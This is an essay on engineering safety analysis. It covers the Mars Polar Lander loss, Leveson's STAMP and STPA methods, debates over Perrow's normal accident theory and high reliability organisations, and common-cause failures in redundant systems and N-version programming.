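The lander was supposed to descend on a parachute and then slow itself with engines. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. Once a leg touched down, the software had to cut the engines within about 50 milliseconds, because continued thrust could tip the lander over.

Nobody heard from the Mars Polar Lander after it reached Mars. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a board to find out why, and JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) describes the most probable sequence. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface, and the movement made at least one touchdown sensor send a brief false signal. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown if two readings in a row were positive. It could not act on that record until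 the radar showed that the lander was 40 metres up. At that height the software checked the sensors, which by then were reading correctly, but it did not erase the earlier record. It therefore shut down the engines, and the lander hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour). Engineers later added one line of code to the next lander's software that would have prevented the shutdown.

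The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can confirm this account. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other plausible causes, such as micrometeoroid damage to the heat shield. But the board had little doubt, and two tests supported its view. Engineers unfolded the legs of a similar lander in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures, and both times the false signals would have shut down the engines.

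The engineers who tested the legs knew about the false signals. To guard against them, one system requirement prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground. But the requirement did not mention false signals, and the team left it out of the more detailed software specification. Under another requirement, the software had to start reading the sensors early to keep the processor load constant. The software therefore met its own specification but arguably not the system requirement behind it. A test of the whole lander could have exposed the problem, but according to SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly during that test, and nobody repeated it with the right wiring.

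### Constraints, controllers and feedback

Leveson calls her model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and gives the full account in *Engineering a Safer World*. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) introduces it with accidents and mishaps in which it is hard to say what failed. In one, on Washington state's car ferries, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars disabled themselves. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

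The device and the ferries both worked, and testing either one alone would have revealed nothing wrong, because the problem existed only when they came together. This is why Leveson and Thomas call safety an emergent property. Engineers can calculate a machine's weight by adding up the weights of its parts, but they cannot work out its safety that way if the parts behave differently together than they do apart.

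STAMP describes how to control such a property. A safety constraint is a limit the system must stay within, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, enforces the constraint by issuing control actions and receives feedback about their effects. It chooses its actions using a process model, its picture of the current state of whatever it controls.

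According to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), accidents often occur when the process model is wrong. In the Mars Polar Lander's model, a single stored value indicated a touchdown that had not happened. At Three Mile Island, the operators wrongly believed that the reactor contained too much water. The first error was in software and the second was human, but in both cases the controller took an action that would have been reasonable if its model had been correct. STAMP lets an analyst treat both errors in the same way, which is probably its most useful feature.

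Treating accidents as failures of control also changes which repairs people consider. Pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the rudder pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce this movement. Without that feedback, the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The best solution was to change the simulator's software, rather than buy stronger pedals or retrain the pilots.

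Broken parts still matter in STAMP as one of several ways to lose control. So do barriers and backup equipment, because they help enforce constraints.

### From the driver to the legislature

Every controller except the highest has another above it. On a railway, the driver controls the train. The company controls the driver through training, timetables and procedures, and it learns from drivers' reports and records of delays and incidents. A regulator controls the company through rules, licences and inspections, and the company reports accidents to it. The legislature controls the regulator through laws and budgets, and it uses hearings and annual reports to find out whether those laws and budgets are working.

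Each of these controllers needs an accurate picture of the level below. A company's managers may receive daily figures on late trains but hardly ever hear about passengers caught in doors. They may then shorten station stops without realising the risk, even if the drivers, who do not set the timetable, are aware of it.

A line from one level to the next means that someone can give instructions, but others may not obey them. Pilots, for example, must generally follow air traffic control but may disobey when the safety of the flight requires it. The process under control can be a machine, the work of a hospital ward, or a company's decision to release an AI model.

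This approach puts much of the responsibility on designers. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues disagree with both Perrow and the Berkeley researchers, arguing that engineers usually choose how complex and tightly coupled a system will be.

### Analysing a set of train doors

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method for applying STAMP before an accident. Its four steps can be illustrated with a metro train that has a driver and automatic doors.

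**Define the losses and hazards.** The loss to prevent is death or injury. Three hazards could lead to it:

1. The doors are open while the train is moving or away from a platform, except in an evacuation.
2. The doors hold or crush a person, or hold something attached to a person.
3. People on the train cannot get away from a danger such as a fire.

Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint, for example that the doors must not hold or crush anyone. "The door sensor fails" is a cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on the list, and naming causes this early can make analysts overlook others. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

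Modeling the control structure means drawing a diagram of the system's commands and feedback. On the train, the driver signals the door controller when to open and close the doors, and controls the motors that move the train. The door controller operates the doors and receives feedback about the train's speed and position, whether the doors have closed and locked, whether something is blocking them, and whether an alarm has gone off. A light in the cab shows the driver that the doors have closed and locked. The diagram can immediately expose a flaw, such as a controller that receives no information about something its decisions depend on.

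**Find the unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to the door controller's two commands:

| How the command is unsafe | Open | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Fire breaks out on a stopped train and the controller does not open the doors | The train is ready to leave and the controller does not close the doors |
| Given when it should not be | The controller opens the doors between stations at full speed | The controller closes the doors while someone is in the doorway |
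| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller opens the doors several minutes after the fire alarm | The controller closes the doors after the train has started to move |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller stops opening the doors before the gap is wide enough to escape through | The controller keeps pushing after the doors have met an arm |

Each entry has to include the circumstances that make the command unsafe, because engineers would have left a command that was never safe out of the design. Closing the doors, for example, is normally safe. Analysts also list unsafe commands that an existing safeguard should catch, because the safeguard may fail.

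Leveson and Thomas say that no fifth type is possible, and their logic is sound. A controller either gives a command or does not, and if it does, the command can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. Every unsafe command therefore fits one of the four types, but an analyst may still fail to think of it.

The same analysis of the driver's commands shows that one unsafe command is to start the train while the doors are holding a passenger. The analyst then looks for scenarios in which a competent driver would do that. The light in the cab might be faulty, a component failure that a fault tree would probably include. But suppose the doors close on a bag strap too thin for the sensors to detect. The light correctly shows that the doors have closed and locked, and the driver takes it to mean that nobody is caught.

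This has happened on real railways. *Summary of learning* (2024), from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes a conductor who thought the door lights showed that nothing was trapped, told a passenger to stand clear and signalled to the driver to start. RAIB also reports that at Notting Hill Gate in London in 2018, the doors of an Underground train closed on a passenger's bag and the door control system did not detect it. She could not free herself, and the train dragged her along the platform and into the tunnel, seriously injuring her. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled the operators in much the same way.

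The analyst also looks for scenarios in which the controller gives the right command but nothing happens, for instance because ice has jammed the doors. Each scenario leads to a requirement or a change in the design. For the trapped strap, the company might give the driver a camera view of every door, or forbid anyone to rely on the light alone. After an earlier accident, RAIB recommended that train and tram companies guard against relying too much on door control systems.

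Safety measures need analysis too, because they can create new hazards. Doors along the edge of a platform keep people off the track, but they also create a space between the platform doors and the train. *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement* (2025), an STPA study of plans to automate part of the driving on Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen line, includes a scenario in which a train leaves with an undetected passenger in that space, which could happen even with both sets of doors working perfectly.

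### CAST and past accidents

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) applies the same model to a past accident. The investigator reconstructs the control structure and asks why it did not prevent the loss. Leveson denies that accidents have a root cause, so the investigator does not stop at the first mistake or broken part.

The findings of JPL's board show what a CAST analysis of the Mars Polar Lander would contain, although the board did not use CAST. The software had a false record of a touchdown. Its designers did not know about the false signals, possibly because the mechanical engineers had not told them in time. The mechanical engineers may not have known how the software would use the signals. JPL had assigned a small team to the project and relied on the contractor, Lockheed Martin, to manage most of the work, which JPL's line managers could barely see. Much of this happened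 because the team had to land on Mars for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, itself a low-budget mission.

An investigator who looked only at the software would recommend the extra line of code, which would protect only landers with the same flaw. Looking at the higher levels leads to changes that could prevent other errors, such as requiring test engineers to send unexpected results to everyone whose software uses the part.

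CAST has the same weakness as Reason's search for latent conditions, since large projects have many gaps in communication and most of them do no harm. An investigator can use CAST to find these gaps, but not to determine how much each one contributed to the accident.

### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas make strong claims for STPA. They compare it with fault trees, event trees, and two other common methods. Failure modes and effects analysis lists the ways each part can fail and what would follow. A hazard and operability study looks for deviations from the intended process, such as too little flow in a pipe. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, analysts using STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts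 did not know about, and only STPA led them to its cause. They also report that STPA took much less time and money.

These claims come from people who developed and teach the method. Their handbook gives no figures and does not name the studies, although it refers readers to presentations at MIT workshops. A longer list of causes is not necessarily better, since the additions may be trivial. It is also surprising that the older methods never found anything that STPA missed, because two groups of analysts would normally differ a little through skill and luck alone.

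The comparisons with a hidden accident are more convincing because the organisers knew a correct answer and the analysts did not. A good test would give equally skilled teams the same time and documents. It would also cover many accidents of different kinds, since a single accident might happen to suit one method.

The Mars Polar Lander is poor evidence that the older methods cannot anticipate some accidents, though Leveson and Thomas use it as an example of one. In September 1999, while the lander was on its way, JPL lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter. More than 50 senior experts then drew up a fault tree for the lander's arrival. According to JPL, it included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. The experts stopped worrying about that signal after Lockheed Martin described how the software worked and how the company had tested it. A second fault tree, made after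 the lander was lost, led investigators to a different error, in the code for switching to a backup receiver. Reviews and tests had missed that error too.

A fault tree can therefore expose a design error in software if the people drawing it ask how the software might go wrong. Leveson and Thomas could reply that the experts started far too late, when the lander was already in space. STPA has the advantage that engineers can begin it before the design exists, and "the software cuts the engines before the lander has landed" would be one of the first unsafe actions they wrote down. But someone would still have had to check the code instead of accepting the contractor's description of it.

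### Objections and replies

Critics most often complain that STPA produces no probabilities. In the toxic tank example, a fault tree showed that a second valve would prevent more overflows than a second sensor. STPA could not have made that comparison. Leveson and Thomas answer that software and people do not fail at random, so failure probabilities for them mean little. They add that calculated probabilities can be very wrong. The manufacturer of one aircraft battery calculated that its cells would release gas once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

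The argument about randomness is only half right. The lander's software would have responded to the same signals in the same way every time, but the length of the false signals varied. If a signal lasts $d$ milliseconds, where $d$ is between 10 and 20, and the software takes a reading every 10 milliseconds, the chance of two positive readings is

$$\frac{d}{10}-1.$$

A signal of 15 milliseconds would therefore be falsely registered as a touchdown half the time. If all three legs sent such a signal, and their timing was independent, the chance that at least one would shut down the engines would be $1-0.5^3$, or about 88 percent. Engineers could have done this calculation easily, but only after they had noticed the flaw. It is better to use STPA to find such flaws and probabilities to decide which to fix first.

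The results are hard to rank without probabilities. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking them by the losses they lead to. This helps if some scenarios end in a death and others in a delay, but nearly every scenario for the train doors ends in death or injury. *STPA Guide*, written by Berger for the Finnish research centre VTT, adds optional extensions to the method and covers the risk priority number. Engineers usually calculate this number by scoring how severe, likely and hard to detect a problem is, and multiplying the scores. It makes a long list manageable, but it brings back the guesses about likelihood that STPA was meant to avoid.

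The lists can be long. If a system has 40 control actions, and analysts find three unsafe situations of each of the four types for every action, they have 480 unsafe control actions. If each of those has five possible causes, they have 2,400 scenarios to review. The usual advice is to begin with a coarse model, in which "the flight crew" is one controller and "climb" is one command, and to add detail later. This postpones some of the work, and can save a lot of it if early design changes remove whole groups of scenarios.

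The results also depend on who does the analysis. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, acknowledges that new practitioners may get stuck on the fourth step, and offers a more formal procedure that lets reviewers check for gaps. The fourth step can also catch some earlier mistakes. If an analyst labels a command as feedback, for example, the third step will miss the danger of the command arriving late, but the fourth should catch it. But no procedure can supply knowledge the analyst lacks. An analyst who had never heard that the lander's legs produced false signals might have written "the sensor gives a wrong reading" without explaining why.

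The hardest objection to answer is that little evidence shows STPA reduces accidents. Leveson credits a systems approach with a spectacular fall in aviation accident rates. But she also says parts of this approach are 70 years old, and it is only now becoming the usual one for the most complex systems. Aviation's record is therefore very weak evidence about STPA itself, which is much newer. Direct evidence would be hard to collect. If a system has one accident in 10,000 years of operation, a method that halved the rate would prevent one accident every 20,000 years.

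## Are serious accidents unavoidable in complex systems?

Perrow thought that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems were inevitable. The Berkeley researchers had seen crews do such work for years with very few, and Leveson thinks engineers can usually design the danger down. They disagree less than it seems, because people use the word "inevitable" for three different claims:

- Some serious accident will happen eventually.
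- Nobody can lower the rate of serious accidents.
- Nobody can foresee what form the next one will take.

It is true of almost anything, bakeries included, that an accident will happen eventually. If accidents occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of at least one in $t$ years is

$$1-e^{-\lambda t},$$

which approaches 1 for any rate above zero. Suppose a country runs 100 plants for 30 years. If each plant has a serious accident once in 1,000 years on average, the chance of at least one is 95 percent. If the average is once in 10,000 years, the chance is 26 percent. An accident is inevitable in the long run either way, but a government could reasonably accept the lower risk and refuse the higher one.

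The claim about foresight, as Downer explains it, is that a stuck valve or a blown fuse looks like thousands of other small faults until it contributes to a disaster. But people can guard against accidents they can't foresee. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has predicted every way it might sink.

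Perrow believed that some accident would come and that nobody could foresee its form. But he praised the improvements in air traffic control and recommended simpler designs, so he did not believe that the rate of accidents was fixed. He did doubt that better management could make an existing reactor or weapons system safe enough, and the Berkeley researchers seem to contradict him on this point.

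### Sagan's study of nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The arsenal looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory because the armed forces had money, discipline and constant training, and no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. Sagan identified where the theories' predictions differed, for example on whether backups make a system safer, and searched the historical record for close calls.

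On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which triggered linked alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so the pilots heard the signal to take off. They had been told that there would be no drills during the crisis, and they started down the runway in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove out in a car and stopped them.

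The other took place on 21 January 1968, when a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near the US base at Thule, Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber in the air there to watch the base's early warning radar, so that commanders could tell an attack on the radar from a broken communications link. The bombs' conventional explosives went off without causing a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed both the radar and the aircraft, and commanders might have mistaken this for the start of a Soviet attack, the error the aircraft was there to prevent.

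Sagan concluded that the history supported Perrow's theory much more strongly than the Berkeley researchers' theory. But Leveson and colleagues observe that readers can take the near-accidents he describes as proof that the country was lucky or that its defences worked well. At Volk Field, a person on the spot noticed the error and acted in time, as the Berkeley researchers would have hoped. Thule is better evidence for Perrow, because a safeguard created the danger. Even there, luck was not the only reason a nuclear explosion was avoided, since engineers had designed the bombs to make one unlikely in a crash.

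The absence of an accidental nuclear detonation does not settle the question either. When Leveson and colleagues wrote in 2009, the record covered a little over 60 years. If the true rate had been one detonation in 20 years, the chance of 60 years without one would have been $e^{-3}$, or about 5 percent. Rates higher than one in 20 years are therefore hard to believe, but the record is consistent with lower rates that almost everyone would find intolerable.

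### Whether the theories are rivals

Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, credits Sagan with starting the debate by calling one theory optimistic and the other pessimistic. La Porte and Rochlin rejected this framing in 1994. La Porte denied that the two approaches competed and said that the Berkeley research could be read as a sequel to Perrow's. The Berkeley group had not tried to describe every hazardous organisation, and never counted NASA, for example, as a high reliability organisation.

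Perrow did not accept the peace offer. He suspected that the researchers had spent so long with their hosts that they had lost their objectivity. (Perrow and Sagan worked mostly from documents written after the event, so each side had a view of these organisations that the other lacked.)

La Porte is right that the main findings are compatible, since an organisation can do far better than its rivals and still have a disaster one day. But the theories conflict about how to prevent accidents. The Berkeley researchers found that backups and overlapping checks made aircraft carriers safer, while Perrow and Sagan thought that these often add new ways to fail. The two sides also disagree about whether one organisation can combine central control with local discretion. Evidence could in principle resolve both disagreements.

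### Wolf's refineries

Very few researchers have tried to test Perrow's theory with numbers. Frederick Wolf of Pacific Lutheran University did so in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). Refineries suit this kind of test because they are all in the same business and have enough minor accidents to count.

The mine safety researcher Sammarco explains the measure in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processing units joined by pipes, with points where staff control or monitor the flow, pressure and temperature. He used these to build an index of the largest number of states the refinery could be in. That number grows very fast as control points are added. If each control point could be low, normal or high, 10 of them would allow 59,049 combinations and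 20 would allow about 3.5 billion.

Wolf found that refineries that combined high complexity with tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions. This is the best statistical support for Perrow's theory, but Sammarco notes that the index Wolf used works only for refineries and was tested on a narrow range of accidents.

A refinery with more pipes also has more places to leak. If every joint had the same small chance of failing, a plant with twice as many joints would have twice as many leaks, without any of the surprising interactions Perrow described. He would class most of those leaks as component failure accidents. To support him fully, a study would have to show that complex refineries have more accidents than their size explains, and that the extra accidents come from combinations of faults.

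Wolf's later work raises a different problem for Perrow. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) reports a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases, based on a sample of 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. Wolf suggested that tight coupling can come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the chemistry. If so, managers with more money could loosen it by keeping spare parts or allowing longer shutdowns for repair, without building a different plant. *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons ?*, a thirty-year reassessment of Perrow's book, also reports criticism that the book's technological determinism is too restricted.

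The way the money is spent seems to matter, though it is hard to say how. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which also covers 70 US refineries over those five years, found a similar link between resources and releases after controlling for complexity and coupling. It found no significant link between releases and capital spending on health, safety and the environment. That spending may do little to prevent releases, or refineries may spend more after accidents, which would hide any benefit.

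### The safety record of airlines

The safety record of airliners is harder to reconcile with Perrow's theory. He placed aircraft in the same cell of his grid as nuclear plants. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed fell 39-fold, from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Over the same decades, aircraft became more complex and the skies more crowded.

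Fatal airline accidents are now so rare that annual figures vary widely. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, counted one fatal accident on scheduled commercial flights in 2023 and ten in 2024. With about 37 million departures in 2024, the rate that year was roughly 0.27 fatal accidents per million departures. Accidents still happen, and a collision over the Potomac River in January 2025 killed 67 people.

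This record shows that people can greatly lower the rate of serious accidents in a complex, tightly coupled system. The risk from normal accidents has probably fallen too. Even if they caused every death in the recent period, the risk from them must have fallen unless they caused less than about 2.6 percent of the deaths in the 1970s. Perrow could answer that most air crashes were component failure accidents and that better engines and maintenance reduced only those, but that could be true only if normal accidents caused that small a share of deaths in the 1970s.

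He can answer better by pointing to how aviation improved. Airlines make millions of flights, so engineers see the same faults many times and can correct them. Controllers also loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft further apart. People have much less experience to learn from with a new kind of reactor or a weapons system never used in war, so expecting the same 39-fold improvement there would be rash.

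### Redundancy and systems that are easy to manage

Leveson and her co-authors criticise both sides. They object that Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy (adding backups). They agree that backups make a system more complicated and can tempt people to take more risks. They cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

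But engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or fit interlocks, which physically prevent unsafe actions. These changes often make a system simpler. Dulac and colleagues consider redundancy one of the least effective and most expensive ways to improve safety.

This undermines the claim that every safety measure adds complexity, but it does less damage to Perrow's overall position, because he recommended simpler designs himself. The remaining dispute is about efficiency. Complex designs are usually more efficient, so somebody has to decide how much efficiency to give up for a simpler one. Leveson and colleagues think engineers can make that trade in most systems, while Perrow expected the people who profit from a system to resist it.

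Dulac and colleagues object that the organisations the Berkeley researchers studied had unusually manageable technology. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and limit what passes between them. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send an aircraft elsewhere. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing, whereas Perrow's theory is about systems that people do not fully understand. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the good safety record of simple, loosely coupled systems supports Perrow, if anything.

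They contrast these organisations with the Space Shuttle programme. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and some of these had backups. At any time, NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force, each allowing the shuttle to fly with a potential problem that engineers had not completely resolved. Two decades after engineers had identified that foam was coming off the fuel tank, they still did not fully understand the problem. NASA would have had to ground the shuttle indefinitely to wait for the kind of knowledge that carrier crews have.

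The comparison with NASA is fair but extreme. Few organisations work with as much uncertainty as NASA did, and the Berkeley group later added a nuclear power station, Diablo Canyon in California, to its cases. Leveson and colleagues also make carrier work sound easier than it is. They themselves describe landing on a carrier as the most difficult task a naval aviator faces, which suggests instead that good crews can master a very hard task if it stays much the same for years.

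### Hopkins, Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objects that Perrow's central terms are too vague to test. Sammarco quotes his complaint about "the absence of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling". Perrow himself admits, in a passage that Leveson and colleagues quote, that he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled a system was partly by how often it had system accidents, and then looked for evidence to match. To the extent that he did, his finding that complex, tightly coupled systems have more of these accidents is circular.

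In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) also disputes Perrow's best example. He argues that management failures, particularly failures to communicate information, readily explain the accident. He adds that Perrow wanted to take the blame off the operators, and that blaming management does this just as well.

The near miss at Davis-Besse on 24 September 1977 supports Hopkins. It began almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident later would. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes it in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014). Five licensed operators had either shut off the injection pumps or agreed to it before he realised what was happening. According to Derivan, an operator who did not control injection this way would have failed the manufacturer's certification exam.

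The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had a chance to correct its training. On 1 November 1977 Kelly, one of its engineers, wrote to colleagues in a memo that the operators at Davis-Besse had stopped the pumps without regard to the pressure, and he suggested new guidelines. Nine days later another employee, Walters, replied that the crew had acted correctly given their training. He and the training department assumed that the pressure and the level in the pressuriser would move in the same direction in any leak, although they had just moved in opposite directions at Davis-Besse.

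Perrow's best reply would be that Davis-Besse stands out only because of what came later. Plants report many minor faults, and before March 1979 this one had caused no serious harm. Downer makes the same argument about normal accidents in general. It is a good answer to the complaint that somebody should have spotted one odd valve among thousands. But Kelly had spotted this event within six weeks, and a colleague later gave a much plainer warning about damage to the core. The message did not get from the engineers to the operators.

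Derivan's account complicates Hopkins's explanation too. Kelly's memo did not mention that the level had risen while the pressure fell. Walters had the event described to him and still misunderstood how the reactor behaved. Better communication would have spread a warning that its own writers only half understood. Derivan thinks that neither Babcock & Wilcox nor its competitor Westinghouse had correctly analysed a leak from the steam at the top of the pressuriser. (He has a personal interest here, since his crew also turned off the pumps, but Walters's memo supports him.)

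So by 1979, people could have foreseen the form of the accident. Perrow could concede this and keep most of his theory, because warning operators about one combination of faults doesn't prepare them for the billions of others. But he would lose his best example. Bourrier also reports that Hopkins came to doubt whether any accident could be a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

### An attempt to reconcile the theories

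In 2009 Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia tried to reconcile the two theories. They argued that the theories seem to conflict because they describe accidents at different points in time. The same crew may catch one wrong setting after another in one month and be overwhelmed by several faults in another.

Perrow rejected the proposal. According to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), the three researchers' rejoinder, he replied that complexity and coupling do not depend on time, and that normal accidents are inevitable in some systems whether or not people follow high reliability practices. He wanted to keep his theory alongside the others, to explain a class of accidents that they could not.

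Perrow's claim about time is hard to reconcile with his own examples. In his account, the captain of the Torrey Canyon tightened the ship's coupling in a single morning. Wolf's refineries are also evidence against the claim, if tight budgets can tighten coupling. Shrivastava and his colleagues are therefore right that a system's risk can change while its basic technology stays the same.

But reconciling the two theories does not make either easier to test. If every safe decade counts as evidence for the Berkeley researchers and every disaster as evidence for Perrow, no record could count against either.

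### Evidence that could settle the question

A fair test would begin by scoring complexity and coupling before any accidents happen, or at least by giving the job to people who do not know the accident records. They would score individual designs, since two plants in the same industry can differ a great deal. Sammarco has shown that something like this is possible for software. He drew a system's requirements as a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which, and measured it in 15 ways. One measure counts the independent paths through a diagram with $n$ points and $e$ arrows:

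$$V = e - n + 2.$$

Four points in a simple chain have three arrows, so $V=1$, and adding four more arrows between them raises $V$ to 5. Sammarco then had 32 people operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. The participants found the complex versions less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use, and five of the 15 measures correlated with their ratings. The experiment did not measure accidents, but engineers could calculate such scores while designing a system and compare them with its accident record years later.

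Accident figures must also account for exposure, meaning the number of flights, landings or years of operation. Roberts once proposed classing an organisation as high reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organisation would qualify. One that had avoided 20,000 possible disasters would pass even if it had also suffered 100 actual ones. They want to use accident rates for a given activity over a common period, and they note that carrier landings have a relatively high rate by this standard.

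The systems compared must also share a hazard. A toy factory may have more complicated machinery than a plant that makes toxic chemicals, but it is much less likely to poison a town.

Even a well-designed study would need many accidents. Suppose researchers compare two groups of plants with equal years of operation, and the complex plants have twice the accident rate of the simple ones. The researchers would need about 75 accidents across both groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Commercial reactors, the systems that worried Perrow most, have had far too few severe accidents for this test. Refineries have had enough releases and fires for the test to be feasible.

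If complex, tightly coupled refineries had no more accidents than simpler ones of the same size and with the same hazards, that would be strong evidence against Perrow's theory. If they had more, and the difference was just as large among refineries that followed high reliability practices, the Berkeley researchers' advice would look much less useful.

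## Can added safeguards and calculated risks be trusted?

Few industries have enough serious accidents for a statistical comparison, and designers cannot wait for accidents to happen. Instead, they add backups and calculate how often all the backups will fail at once. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, points out that designers need the backups to calculate failure rates too low to measure. Engineers can test a part often enough to learn that it fails once in 10,000 uses, but they cannot test anything often enough to measure one failure in 100 million. They can calculate that lower rate for a system with two of the parts by multiplying the parts' failure rates, but this is valid only if the parts fail independently.

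### What a shared cause does to a backup

On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. A 747 can fly on one engine. Engineers had thought it practically impossible to lose all four on one flight, but nobody had considered ash. The engines restarted after the aircraft glided out of the ash, and the crew landed in Jakarta.

This was a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for a shared reason. (Older papers often say "common-mode". Watson and Edwards (1979), in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems*, drew up a classification after studying the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries.)

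A little sharing is enough to spoil the arithmetic. Suppose a cooling pump fails on a fraction $q$ of demands, and a fraction $\beta$ of those failures have causes that would stop every other pump too, such as a flooded room. With $n$ pumps, where $n$ is at least two, the chance that all of them fail is about

$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^n.$$

If each pump fails once in 1,000 demands, the results are roughly these:

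| Pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The second pump still makes the system ten times less likely to fail. The third removes less than 1 percent of the remaining risk, because nearly all of that risk comes from the flooded room. Moving one of the two pumps elsewhere would reduce the risk far more. If the move cut the shared fraction of failures to one in a hundred, two pumps would fail together about once in 91,000 demands.

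Many shared causes of failure are harder to spot than a flood. When the Ariane 5 rocket first flew in 1996, its guidance computer and the identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because a number was too large for them to handle. On a three-engined Lockheed airliner, the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines of all three engines without the rings that prevent leaks.

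Engineers try to make backups different from one another. Some aircraft, for example, measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Downer thinks such diversity helps but cannot make backups completely independent, partly because designers tend to share assumptions about normal conditions. If the designers of two very different engines both allowed only for 4-pound birds, both engines will be vulnerable to a 20-pound swan.

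### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the computer follows the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in 1984 and published the results in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

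Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more should have failed together on about 127 of the million cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, when testing the angle between three points, several students accounted for only one of the two ways the points can lie on a straight line. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

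Voting would still have been worthwhile. Going by the published results, if three of the programs were picked at random, at least two would have failed on the same case about 37 times per million cases on average, compared with 702 failures per million for a single program. That is a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

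Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and theirs were short, at most about 1,000 lines. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the two answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how people develop the software would do little to reduce shared failures. The method has attracted interest again because language models have made programs cheap to write, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Versions from a single model may well share more mistakes than those of 27 students, but testing this would require repeating the experiment.

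### How extra protection can backfire

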